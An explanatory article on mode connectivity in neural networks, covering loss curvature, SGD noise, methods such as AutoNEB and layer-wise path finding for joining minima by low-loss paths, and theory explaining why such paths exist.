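# Flat low-loss paths between neural network minima, and what they mean for which minimum training selects

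## Loss, curvature and noise in neural network training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples, such as correctly labeled photographs. Large networks have far more weights than they need to fit the examples, so there are many solutions, and two training runs on the same examples usually end with different weights. Some researchers study how these solutions lie relative to one another, and whether the weights can move from one solution to another while the network still fits the examples along the way. Others study which solutions training tends to reach. If the solutions are connected, a question for both groups is whether training moves along the connections.

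### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A network's weights, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, plotted a slice of such a space for an image classifier with about a million weights. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained language models with 93 million and 170 million weights, which is small for a language model. Nobody can picture spaces with this many dimensions, so the hills and valleys described below are two-dimensional stand-ins, which sometimes mislead.

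Each point in weight space has a training loss, a single number for how badly the network with those weights does on the training examples. If Lᵢ(θ) is the error on example i when the weights are θ, the training loss over n examples is the average:

L(θ) = (L₁(θ) + … + Lₙ(θ)) / n

It helps to think of the loss as a height above weight space. Low ground is where the network fits its examples well.

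Gradient descent is the standard way down. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss in every direction and points straight uphill, so each step goes the other way:

new θ = θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Computing the full gradient for one step requires running every training example through the network, so in practice people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random sample, the minibatch. The number of examples in the minibatch is the batch size, B. Besides saving computation, there are other reasons to use SGD. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, gives statistical reasons and reasons related to the shape of the loss.

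Strictly speaking, a minimum is a point from which no small move leads down. The literature uses the word more loosely, for the weights at which a training run ends with low loss, whether or not the slope there is exactly zero. (Draxler and colleagues at one point put the word in quotation marks for this reason.)

### Curvature

At the bottom of a valley the slope is zero, so the slope cannot tell one minimum from another. How fast the ground rises around it can. Take a loss over just two weights, x and y:

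L(x, y) = ½(100x² + y²)

This loss surface is a long, narrow bowl with its bottom at (0, 0). Moving 0.1 from there in the x direction raises the loss by 0.5, while the same move in the y direction raises it by only 0.005. The curvature is 100 in the x direction and 1 in the y direction.

For a general loss, the second derivatives fill a square table with one row and one column per weight. This table is the Hessian. For the bowl above it has 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Turn the bowl at an angle to the axes and the other entries fill up too, but there are still two perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors, in which the curvatures are 100 and 1. Those curvatures are the eigenvalues, and turning the bowl does not change them. A network with a million weights has a million eigenvalues λᵢ. Close to a minimum θ*, they give the loss to a good approximation:

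L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½(λ₁u₁² + λ₂u₂² + …)

where uᵢ is the distance from the minimum along the i-th eigenvector.

Curvature also limits the learning rate. On the example bowl, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − 100η and y by 1 − η. With η = 0.01, x reaches zero in a single step, while y still has 99% of its distance to go. With η = 0.03, the factor for x is −2, so each step lands on the opposite side of the valley, twice as far out, and training diverges. This happens whenever η exceeds 0.02, which is 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) gives the same limit for any quadratic bowl, but notes that in a deep network the curvatures vary dramatically between layers and change during training. Zhou and colleagues saw something similar in their language models, where the largest eigenvalues were very high at the start and then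 dropped steeply. When they raised the learning rate to its full value within the first 16 steps, the loss spiked, and the spikes were higher at larger learning rates.

A minimum is sharp if the loss rises steeply around it, meaning the Hessian has large eigenvalues there, and flat if the loss rises slowly. There is no single agreed measure of flatness. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the inverse of the geometric mean of the Hessian's ten largest eigenvalues. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) measures the distance from the minimum at which the loss passes a threshold in each of 500 random directions, then computes a volume from those distances.

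Most such measures depend on how a network's weights are scaled across layers, even when the scaling doesn't change the function the network computes. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. In these networks, doubling all the weights in one layer and halving those in the next leaves every output the same but changes the eigenvalues of the Hessian, so the same function can sit at a sharper or flatter point.

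If the second curvature in the example is zero, so that L = ½ · 100x², the bowl becomes a straight trough. Every point on the line x = 0 is then a minimum, and the loss stays constant along that line. The curvature across the trough is still 100, so all of these minima are still sharp by a measure based on the largest Hessian eigenvalue.

### Gradient noise

SGD keeps moving even at a minimum of the average loss. Suppose a model has one weight w and two training examples, with errors ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)². One example pulls the weight towards 1 and the other towards −1. The average loss is lowest at w = 0, where the full gradient is zero. With a batch size of one, however, SGD uses a gradient of either −1 or +1 at that point, depending on which example it draws, so the weight moves by the learning rate η in one direction or the other.

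Gradient noise is the difference between the gradient on a random minibatch and the gradient on the whole training set. It averages to zero over many draws. Its variance is proportional to 1/B, where B is the batch size, because differences between the examples' gradients cancel more in a larger batch.

The learning rate η also affects the noise. Each step adds a random displacement with variance proportional to η²/B, where B is the batch size. The number of steps needed to descend a given distance is proportional to 1/η, so the variance accumulated over that distance is proportional to η/B. Yang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both use this ratio to measure noise strength, and it is often called the temperature, by analogy with physics. Zhou and colleagues infer that raising the batch size late in training should have much the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

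The noise is also stronger in some directions than in others, broadly following the curvature, and this pattern affects where training ends up. Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025), in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compared three algorithms on artificial loss landscapes with two weights: plain gradient descent, SGD, and gradient descent with added random noise unrelated to the data. They made each landscape by drawing 30 functions, with repeats, from a pool of 30 and averaging them. An unlucky draw could create a false minimum, where the training loss was low but the loss over the whole pool was high. Over 100 runs, SGD finished with an average test loss of 5.33, against roughly 11 and 14 for the other two. In the landscape that the researchers map in detail, SGD settled in the good minimum even though the false one was both deeper and broader. These landscapes are much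 simpler than a real network's, but they show that random noise unrelated to the data is not a substitute for the noise that comes from sampling the data.

### Drift and diffusion

Because the minibatches are random, a network trained twice from the same starting weights can end with different weights. We can follow a single run, whose path through weight space is jagged and unpredictable. Or we can imagine thousands of runs from the same start, each with its own random draws, and track what fraction of them is in each region of weight space over time. As the number of runs grows, these fractions approach a probability distribution over weights.

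The cloud of runs is much more predictable than any single run. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026), for instance, gives equations for the cloud's average position and for its covariance, which measures how far it has spread in each direction. In a real experiment, the cloud contains few runs. Yang and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits 20 times from the same starting weights at each setting of the learning rate η and batch size B, and the endpoints lay further apart when the noise was stronger.

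A cloud like this can change in two ways, as a drop of ink does in water. In still water, the drop stays in place and slowly spreads as molecules knock the ink about at random. This is diffusion. In a river, the current also carries the whole drop downstream, which is drift. In a steady current of speed v, the centre of the drop moves a distance vt in time t, while the width of the blur grows as √(2Dt), where D measures how strong the random knocking is. In a hundred times as long, the current carries the ink a hundred times as far, but the blur becomes only ten times as wide. Either can happen without the other, since still water has diffusion without drift, and a river would carry the drop along without spreading it if the random knocking stopped.

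The slope of the loss is the most obvious source of drift in training, since it moves the whole cloud downhill. Gradient noise spreads the cloud out, which is called density diffusion. The Fokker–Planck equation, which physicists use to describe how such clouds move, has one term for drift and one for diffusion.

### Many minima, one training run

In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the runs from a shared start ended in separate clusters of points, all with zero training error, and the loss rose along the straight lines between the clusters. Draxler and colleagues trained ten networks of each design from different random starts. In their deeper designs, any two networks shared at most 70% of their mistakes on test images, so the networks differed in behaviour as well as in their parameters. Such minima have equal or nearly equal training loss, which leaves open what determines the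 one a training run reaches.

The minimum that training selects need not be arbitrary. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) analyses a model that is simple enough to solve exactly and has infinitely many perfect minima of widely varying sharpness. In the limit of a very small learning rate, SGD ends at the same sharpness wherever it starts. The loss cannot explain this, because it is equally low at all the minima.

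Which minimum training selects matters because two networks with equal training loss can perform very differently on new data. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, produced bad minima on purpose. They trained image classifiers on randomly labelled pictures until the networks had memorised them, then switched to the correct labels and continued with plain SGD. A ResNet18, a standard image classifier, reached 100% accuracy on its training pictures from both these spoiled weights and an ordinary random start. On new pictures it scored 84.8% from the ordinary start and 56.0% from the spoiled one. Plain SGD had hardly moved the spoiled weights, stopping at a nearby point that fitted the data. This start was highly artificial, and the damage almost disappeared when the researchers randomly distorted the training pictures and penalised large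 weights (94.2% against 94.7%). Ordinary practice therefore offers a good deal of protection against bad minima, but low training loss alone does not.

Fan and colleagues got a similar contrast without any false labels. A network trained on all 60,000 images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, also fits a small sample of 60 of them, as does one trained on those 60 alone, so both are minima of the 60-image loss. In one design, the first kind of network classified 97.7% of new digits correctly and the second 67.5%. For language models, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier work on models with identical loss but different accuracy on later tasks. In its own runs, loss on held-out text did rank the models by quality, with correlations from fairly weak (0.38) to strong (0.88).

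Much of the interest in which minimum SGD selects comes from the idea that networks at flat minima do better on new data. *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (2025) gives the intuition that new data shift the loss surface slightly, which raises the loss only a little at a flat minimum but a lot at a sharp one. This rule of thumb has support, but it also has clear exceptions. In the experiment with 60 digits, the network that did far better on new digits was at the sharper minimum. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that standard techniques for improving performance on new data often lead to sharper minima. Which minimum training reaches would still matter if flatness turned out to be a poor guide to quality.

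Draxler and colleagues claim that "essentially flat" curved paths join the minima, so the minima are better seen as points in one connected region of low loss than as the bottoms of separate valleys. In *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) instead treat the selection of a minimum as a process of escape, in which noise carries the weights out of one valley, over a barrier and into the next. They cite the flat paths but disregard them, arguing that SGD has almost no noise in directions without curvature, so density diffusion along such a path is "ignorable".

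## How low-loss paths between minima are found, and how low they are

A straight line through weight space, the most obvious path from one trained network to another, rarely keeps the loss low. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained two copies of VGG-16, an image classifier, from different random starts. Each misclassified about 7% of test images. The network halfway between them, whose weights are the average of theirs, misclassified 90%, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

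A loss barrier is the rise in loss from a minimum to the highest point on a path leading out of it. For straight lines, Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), instead measures the rise from the average loss of the two ends. Even when there is a barrier on the straight line between two minima, a curved path may avoid it. In early 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues independently found curved paths on which the loss stays low. Researchers call this finding mode connectivity, where "mode" means a minimum that training reaches. Linear mode connectivity is the special case in which the loss stays low along the straight line. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that linear mode connectivity typically fails for the raw weights but often appears after researchers rearrange one network's weights in ways that leave its outputs unchanged.

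### The path with the lowest peak

Infinitely many continuous paths join two minima θ₁ and θ₂, and some climb higher than others. The minimum energy path (MEP) is the one whose highest loss is as low as possible:

MEP(θ₁, θ₂) = the path p from θ₁ to θ₂ with the smallest value of max L(θ), taken over all θ on p

The term "energy" comes from chemistry, where the height of the landscape is the energy of a molecule. A minimum energy path (MEP) keeps its highest point as low as possible, like a route that crosses mountains at the lowest pass, regardless of its length or average height. A path that is level except for one tall spike therefore scores as badly as a path that is as high as the spike all the way.

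A computer can find the minimum energy path (MEP) for a network with only two weights by laying a fine grid over the loss landscape and comparing routes across it, but such a grid is impossible with a million weights. Draxler and colleagues instead used Automated Nudged Elastic Band (AutoNEB), an approximate method from the study of molecules.

### How AutoNEB bends a straight line

AutoNEB represents a path as a chain of points in weight space, called pivots, joined by straight segments. Each pivot is a complete network. The two end pivots are the trained networks, which stay fixed while AutoNEB moves the others.

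1. Place a few pivots at equal distances along the straight line between the two minima.
2. At each pivot, compute the gradient of the loss on a random minibatch. Remove the part of it that points along the path, and move the pivot a small step downhill using what remains.
3. Slide the pivots along the path so that they are equally spaced again, then return to step 2.
4. After a thousand or more repetitions, measure the loss at nine places between each pair of neighbouring pivots. Insert a new pivot where the loss is too far above a straight-line estimate from the two neighbours. "Too far" means by at least 20% of the difference between the highest and lowest loss on the path.
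5. Start another cycle with the longer chain.

The method depends on step 2, which removes the part of the gradient that points along the path. Suppose the path runs in the x direction at some pivot and the gradient there is (3, 4). AutoNEB discards the 3 and moves the pivot in the direction (0, −4), perpendicular to the path. If it used the whole gradient, the pivots would slide down towards the two ends and leave hardly any points on the high middle of the path, where accurate measurements of the loss matter.

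The older version of the method used imaginary springs to keep the pivots apart. Weak springs let the pivots slide away from high-loss regions, while stiff springs pulled the chain tight, making it cut across bends in the valley. Draxler and colleagues found no stiffness that worked well across different landscapes, so they removed the springs and respaced the pivots directly at every step.

The search ran 14 cycles for each pair of minima. The first six used a learning rate of 0.1, with 1,000 steps in each of the first four and 2,000 in each of the next two. Four cycles of 1,000 steps at 0.01 followed, then another four at 0.001. For a ResNet-20, a 20-layer classifier, one or two segments between pivots typically still crossed regions of high loss after the first cycle. By the end of the fourth cycle, the highest loss on the path had fallen by a factor of five. The first round at 0.01 halved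 it again, and the last four cycles changed little. A full run takes about as much computation as training the network once.

### Local paths and a bound for every pair

AutoNEB improves a path by small sideways moves, so it can get stuck on a path that no small move improves, even when a lower one exists elsewhere. Such a path is a local MEP, and its peak may be well above that of the true MEP. The peak of any path found is still an upper bound on the true barrier. For example, if a path peaks at 0.03, the true MEP cannot peak higher. Failing to find a low path does not show that none exists.

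Joining paths end to end gives more ceilings for free. If the path from A to B peaks at 0.02 and the one from B to C peaks at 0.03, then going from A to C by way of B never takes the loss above 0.03. In symbols, with L*(A, C) for the peak of the true MEP and L(A, B) for the peak of a path already found:

L*(A, C) ≤ max{L(A, B), L(B, C)}

Ten minima make 45 pairs, but nine paths are enough to connect them all. Draxler and colleagues first joined one minimum to each of the other nine. They then removed the path with the highest peak, which split the minima into two groups, and ran AutoNEB on a new pair, one from each group. If the new path had a lower peak, it replaced the old one. Repeating this approximates the minimum spanning tree, the set of nine connecting paths with the lowest peaks. The ceiling for any pair is the highest peak on the route between them through the tree.

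The published peaks are averages over the paths in the tree, so they leave out the worst local MEPs by design. They can also understate the ceiling for a typical pair. One high path in the middle of the tree, with five minima on each side, would set the ceiling for 25 of the 45 pairs but would be only one of the nine paths in the average.

### The peaks for image classifiers

The experiments covered ten minima for each network design on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes. In the deeper designs, the networks' mistakes overlap only partly, so the paths connect different solutions rather than copies of one. The table shows selected results.

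| Data | Network | Training loss at the minima | Training loss at the peak | Test error at the minima | Highest test error on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CNN-12 | 0.5428 | 0.6381 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 0.0162 | 0.0324 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-100-12-BC | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 0.0428 | 0.2978 | 30.3% | 32.4% |
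| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-100-12-BC | 0.0050 | 0.0223 | 23.7% | 24.6% |

CNN-12 is a small network with a single convolutional layer, while the ResNets and DenseNets are deep networks with shortcuts between layers. The loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. Giving every class equal probability produces a loss of 2.3 with ten classes and 4.6 with a hundred. A loss of 0.0324 means the correct class typically gets a probability of about 97%.

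By that measure, the ResNet-20 path is very low. The probability of the correct class dips from about 98% at the ends to 97% at the peak. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 it falls from about 96% to 74%, a substantial drop, even though the loss is still far below that of an untrained network. Ratios of losses can instead make a path look higher than it is. On the DenseNet path for CIFAR-10, the peak loss is about five times the loss at the ends, but only because the loss at the ends is almost zero.

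Draxler and colleagues also compared the peaks with the loss during ordinary training. A ResNet-56 took 136 epochs, or passes through the training set, to train on CIFAR-100, and its training loss first dropped below the path's peak at epoch 71. The worst network on the path therefore has about the same training loss as a network halfway through training. For the larger DenseNet, the loss first dropped below the peak at epoch 205 of 266. The phrase "essentially no barriers" in the paper's title describes the DenseNets much better than this ResNet.

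The researchers report that barriers shrink as networks get wider and deeper. On CIFAR-10, the rise in loss from minimum to peak fell from 0.095 to 0.058 as the one-layer network grew from 12 channels to 96. Adding a second convolutional layer to the 48-channel network cut the rise from 0.058 to 0.016, although a third brought it back up to 0.025. The ResNets on CIFAR-100 fit the claim less well. Their peak loss fell from 1.15 with 8 layers to 0.21 with 44, then rose to 0.30 with 56. But deeper ResNets fit the data better, which lowers the loss along the whole path, including at the minima. The rise from minimum to peak increased from 0.07 with 8 layers to 0.26 with 56.

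The paths have simple shapes. Individual weights change smoothly along them and deviate most from the straight line near the peak. The paths are from 50% longer to 2.5 times longer than the straight line.

### A curve with one bend

Garipov and colleagues showed that a much simpler path can do the job. They joined the two trained networks, w₁ and w₂, by two straight segments that meet at a third point, θ. As t runs from 0 to 1, the path is:

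φ(t) = 2(tθ + (½ − t)w₁) for t up to ½

φ(t) = 2((t − ½)w₂ + (1 − t)θ) for t from ½ onwards

The two networks w₁ and w₂ stay fixed, and only the bend θ is trained, starting halfway between them. Each step picks a random t, measures the loss of the network at φ(t) on a minibatch, and moves θ in the direction that lowers that loss. Because t is random, repeating this reduces the average loss along the path. The same method works for a smooth Bezier curve, φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂, which bends towards θ without reaching it. An epoch usually takes less than 1.5 times as long as one of ordinary training.

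Unlike AutoNEB, the method lowers the average and not the peak, so a narrow spike could in principle survive. Garipov and colleagues therefore checked 121 evenly spaced values of t on each curve and recorded the highest training loss:

| Data and network | At the ends | Straight line | One bend | Bezier curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.040 | 2.569 | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-158 | 0.015 | 2.613 | 0.047 | 0.022 |
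| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.141 | 4.941 | 0.200 | 0.141 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 | 0.080 | 5.530 | 0.109 | 0.098 |

These losses include a penalty on large weights, so they are not directly comparable with the AutoNEB results. They are still much lower than the losses along the straight line. On the VGG-16 Bezier curve for CIFAR-10, the average loss was 0.03, lower than the loss at the ends. The networks at the ends were therefore not at the lowest points in the area, and are minima only in the loose sense used in the literature.

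Test error along the paths mostly stayed close to its value at the ends. For ResNet-164, it rose from 24.4% to at most 26.1%. But for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, test error rose from 4.6% at the ends to 10.4% on the one-bend path, even though the training loss hardly changed.

The method also worked on a small language model, a recurrent network that predicts the next word in English text. The usual score for such models is perplexity, roughly the number of words over which the prediction is evenly spread. On held-out text, perplexity was 79 at the ends of the paths, 84 at the worst point of the Bezier curve and 616 at the worst point of the straight line.

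There also seem to be many low-loss paths. The researchers trained two bends for the same pair of VGG-16 networks, starting both from the same midpoint but using different random draws. The bends ended up 29.6 apart in weight space, compared with 50 between the networks themselves. As the researchers widened the last layers of a smaller network, the highest loss on the curve came closer to the loss at its ends, and the curve became shorter relative to the straight line.

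Paths between minima have to be judged by their loss, because accuracy alone is too easy to preserve. In a ReLU network without batch normalisation (a step that rescales the signals inside a network), shrinking all the weights towards zero in the right proportions also shrinks the outputs. The largest output stays the largest, so the network gives every picture the same label. A path that runs almost to zero and back out therefore joins any two such networks without lowering accuracy. The training loss rises substantially on that path, because the predictions become less confident.

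### Minima from different training methods

Both groups joined networks that they had trained in the same way from different random starts. Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary SGD and then made six variants, changing one thing each time:

- the batch size, from 100 to 4,000;
- the optimiser, from SGD to Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for every weight;
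- the schedule by which the learning rate falls;
- the penalty on large weights, now a hundred times weaker;
- the random starting weights, now more widely spread;
- the random cropping of the training pictures, which they switched off.

For each variant, Gotmare and colleagues trained a one-bend path to the original network. Within a few epochs, every point on these paths classified held-out images almost as well as the networks at the ends. All six paths meet at the original network, so they also connect every variant to every other. The batch-size result matters most for the question of which minimum training selects, because earlier experiments had linked large batches to sharper minima. If that link holds here, a low-loss path runs between a sharp minimum and a flat one. However, Gotmare and colleagues report these results as accuracy rather than loss, so they give no barrier heights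 for the six paths.

### Moving one layer at a time

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, cast doubt on the reliability of both original methods. The training code that Garipov and colleagues released uses the same random seed unless the user changes it. Two runs with the default seed therefore start from identical weights and produce networks that are close together and easy to connect. When Tian and colleagues trained a VGG-16 from different starting weights and applied the curve method, the training loss on the path rose above 1.15.

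The flaw in the released program does not show that the published numbers came from neighbouring minima. Garipov and colleagues state that they used different random starts, and they ran their curve experiments in TensorFlow, whereas the released program uses PyTorch. The failed attempt is harder to dismiss, although it involved only one pair.

AutoNEB did no better when Tian and colleagues ran the original program four times on ResNet-20 with its standard settings. The peak losses were 0.52, 0.54, 1.54 and 1.65, compared with a published average of 0.0324. Part of the gap may come from the spanning tree, which discards bad paths. But even the lowest of the four peaks was sixteen times the published average, so the spanning tree probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

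Their own method, low-loss path finding (LLPF), moves a single network from one minimum to the other in thousands of small steps. Each step begins by moving some of the layers slightly towards the destination. Mixing unrelated weights narrows their spread, which makes further training harder, so LLPF then rescales each layer to its original spread. A little ordinary training brings the loss back under a chosen threshold, and a second rescaling completes the step. Success depends on the order in which the layers are moved. A good rule is to start with those nearest the input and add the later ones in stages. When the researchers moved all the layers of a ResNet-18 together from start to finish, the network hit a barrier and stopped making progress.

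With the right order, LLPF consistently found low-loss paths. Over at least ten pairs of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, the training loss stayed around 0.04, and extra tuning and computation brought one path below 0.006. The method also worked on a compact transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), on several newer image classifiers, and on a pair of minima deliberately made sharper than usual. It could join networks trained with different learning rates and weight penalties. But for one pair of transformers that AutoNEB had failed to connect, the loss on LLPF's path peaked just under 0.3. On the ResNet-18 paths, the test loss rose although the training loss did not.

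### Other kinds of model

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, adapted LLPF to a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures, and to NanoCLIP, which learns to match photographs with captions. For both, they had to move the layers in a different order than in classifiers. In the diffusion model, they moved matching layers from the two halves of the network in adjacent stages, working from the outside in. In NanoCLIP, they alternated between the part that handles pictures and the part that handles text. They also replaced SGD with Adam in the bursts of training, because SGD often failed to bring the loss back down.

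For the image generator, the training loss peaked at 0.03, compared with 0.17 on AutoNEB's path. For NanoCLIP, it peaked at 0.09, compared with 6.69. These results come from one pair of networks for each model, so they show that low-loss paths can exist outside classification, but not how common they are.

For the image generator, training loss did not fully reflect image quality. Yao and colleagues generated 1,000 images with each of 41 networks spaced along the path and scored how closely the images resembled real ones. The networks in the middle generally scored worse than those at the ends, even though their training loss was nearly the same.

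The lowest peak loss comes from a toy problem. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, applied LLPF to small transformers that add two numbers modulo 97. The loss on the path stayed below 0.0015 and the accuracy above 99.85%, with little variation over ten repeats. They conjecture that all the weights with a loss of 0.0015 or less form a single connected region. The ten repeats make this plausible for the networks that training produces, but they cannot test it for low-loss weights that training never reaches. None of these experiments involves a large language model.

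### Whether training uses these paths

Every search that has found one of these paths started with both endpoints known, but a training run isn't given an endpoint in advance. It is fair to object that such a search shows only that a low-loss path exists, not that training ever follows it.

The way the methods work supports the objection. AutoNEB ignores the slope along the path at every step and spaces out the pivots by rule, so we can't infer from its success how SGD would move there. The one-bend method adjusts only the bend and doesn't move a network along the path. LLPF comes closest to ordinary training, because it uses such training to help move a single network along the whole path, but it has to push the network towards the destination before every burst of training. Joining two ResNet-18 networks this way took the equivalent of at least 3,584 epochs, while training each of them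 took 30. The searches also don't establish how wide the paths are, and a narrow path in a space of a million dimensions would be hard to enter by chance.

Any theory in which noise lifts the weights over a barrier needs the barrier's height, and the straight line between two minima greatly overestimates it. For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, the loss reaches 5.53 along the straight line, but another path between the minima peaks below 0.1.

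Training runs themselves also give some evidence of connected low-loss regions. Garipov and colleagues continued training a partly trained ResNet-164 while the learning rate rose and fell every four epochs, saving the weights each time the rate reached its lowest value. On the straight lines between consecutive saved networks, the loss was lower than at the networks themselves. Judging from the saved networks, then, the run was moving through a connected region of low loss. It did not go as far as a separate training run would have, since two networks saved from one such run disagreed on 14.6% of test images, compared with 20.0% for two trained independently.

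Gotmare and colleagues ran a similar test on a VGG-16. Under ordinary SGD, the loss fell almost steadily, with no barrier, along the straight lines from the weights at epoch 55 to those at epochs 65 and 165. They then trained with warm restarts, in which the learning rate repeatedly jumps back up to its starting value. The straight line between the weights at epochs 70 and 150 now crossed a region of high loss, but the loss stayed low along a fitted path with one bend between the same endpoints. These two paths don't show whether training itself crossed the barrier or went around it.

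## Why the paths exist, and whether networks along them behave alike

A network with only as many neurons as its task needs can have minima that are not connected by any low-loss path. Adding a single neuron can be enough to create such a path. Draxler and colleagues illustrate this with a network small enough to work through by hand.

### Swapping two neurons

The task is XOR, or "exclusive or". The network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two hidden neurons are enough. One solution with ReLU units is:

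A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = A − 2B

With one input on, A is 1 and B is 0, so the output is 1. With both on, A is 2 and B is 1, so the output is 0.

Swapping the two neurons gives a second minimum. A gets B's incoming weights and its output weight of −2, and B gets A's. The output stays the same, because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter, but the weights are at a different point in weight space. Any path between the two minima must take A's output weight from 1 to −2, so at some point that weight is zero and only B affects the output. A single neuron cannot compute XOR, so the network gets at least one of the four answers wrong at that point.

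A third neuron, C, removes the obstacle. It starts with an output weight of zero.

1. Change C's incoming weights until they match B's.
2. Shift the output weight of −2 gradually from B to C.
3. Change B's incoming weights until they match A's.
4. Shift the output weight of 1 from A to B.
5. Change A's incoming weights until they match C's.
6. Shift the output weight of −2 from C to A.

A and B have now traded places, C is idle again, and all four answers stayed correct throughout. The swap needs only two kinds of move. If a neuron's output weight is zero, its incoming weights can be changed freely, and if two neurons have identical incoming weights, an output weight can be split between them in any proportion. Draxler and colleagues note that an extra layer of two neurons also allows a zero-loss path.

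This example joins two orderings of the same network, whereas the image classifiers in their experiments made different mistakes. They offer a looser argument for the classifiers. A large network can usually make up for a slight change to one weight by readjusting the others, and you can then change another weight in the same way. This makes it plausible that a minimum has low-loss surroundings, but doesn't guarantee that the adjustments ever lead to a particular other minimum.

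### How much spare capacity is enough

Freeman and Bruna (2016), in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, found the same obstacle in a two-neuron ReLU network with data from two clusters. Both orderings of the neurons can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, but every path between them reaches a loss of at least ½. They also argue that data can be designed to create such barriers for a ReLU network of any size. A general theorem must therefore either allow a small rise in loss or make strong assumptions about the network or the data.

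Freeman and Bruna's theorem allows the loss to rise slightly along the path. It assumes one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons, a cap on the size of each neuron's incoming weights and a penalty on the output weights. The loss is the squared error over the whole distribution of possible data, not over a training set. If two such networks each have a loss of at most λ, a path joins them on which the loss never exceeds the larger of λ and a number ε. As m grows, ε shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/d), where d is the number of inputs.

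The proof relies on some neurons in a wide enough layer having nearly the same incoming weights, so that one can replace several. The spare neurons can then form a small network that performs well, and both ends of the path can be connected to that same network.

The guaranteed bound on ε shrinks extremely slowly as neurons are added. Halving it takes 2^d times as many neurons, where d is the number of inputs. That is about a thousand times as many for 10 inputs, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. The theorem gives a believable reason for the paths to exist, but it can't explain why the barriers in real image classifiers are so low.

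Baturin (2026), in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, extends the argument to other losses, including cross-entropy for two classes. The network again has a single hidden layer and the same kinds of limit on its weights, but no bias terms. Baturin proves that any two networks below a fixed level of penalised loss are connected by a path along which that loss exceeds the level by at most a constant times m^(−1/(d−1)), provided the level is above the lowest loss achievable at any width. With a single input, four neurons are enough for this excess to be zero. If the level instead falls with the best achievable loss as the network widens, the guarantee weakens to m^(−1/(d+1)). Both rates are still far too slow to be useful for images.

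Baturin also tested 900 pairs of trained networks with one, two or four inputs and between 8 and 128 hidden neurons. Some pairs of 8-neuron networks had large barriers. For all 720 pairs with 16 or more neurons, the loss rose by less than 0.00002 along the better of two constructed paths, compared with a median rise of 0.048 along the straight line. This is much better than the theorem guarantees, partly because training had left some neurons idle. The construction needs four free neurons, and every network with at least 32 neurons already had four or more that contributed nothing, so none had to be merged.

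### Trained networks that can lose half their neurons

In *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, Kuditipudi and colleagues (2019) assume less about the width and more about the trained network, which they require to be dropout stable. A network is dropout stable if switching off about half the neurons in its layers and rescaling the rest raises the loss by no more than some small ε. They prove that a path made of straight segments joins any two such networks, and that the loss along it is at most ε above the higher of the two endpoint losses.

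With one hidden layer, the construction is close to the XOR swap. The path first fades out the half of network P's neurons that the network doesn't need, while rescaling the other half. The idle neurons then take on the incoming weights of the useful half of network Q, which doesn't change the output because their output weights are zero. Next, P's remaining neurons fade out while Q's fade in. The incoming weights stay fixed during each fade, so the network's output changes along a straight line, and a convex loss such as cross-entropy is never higher along that line than at its worse end. Finally, the path moves Q's neurons to their proper places and restores Q's other half.

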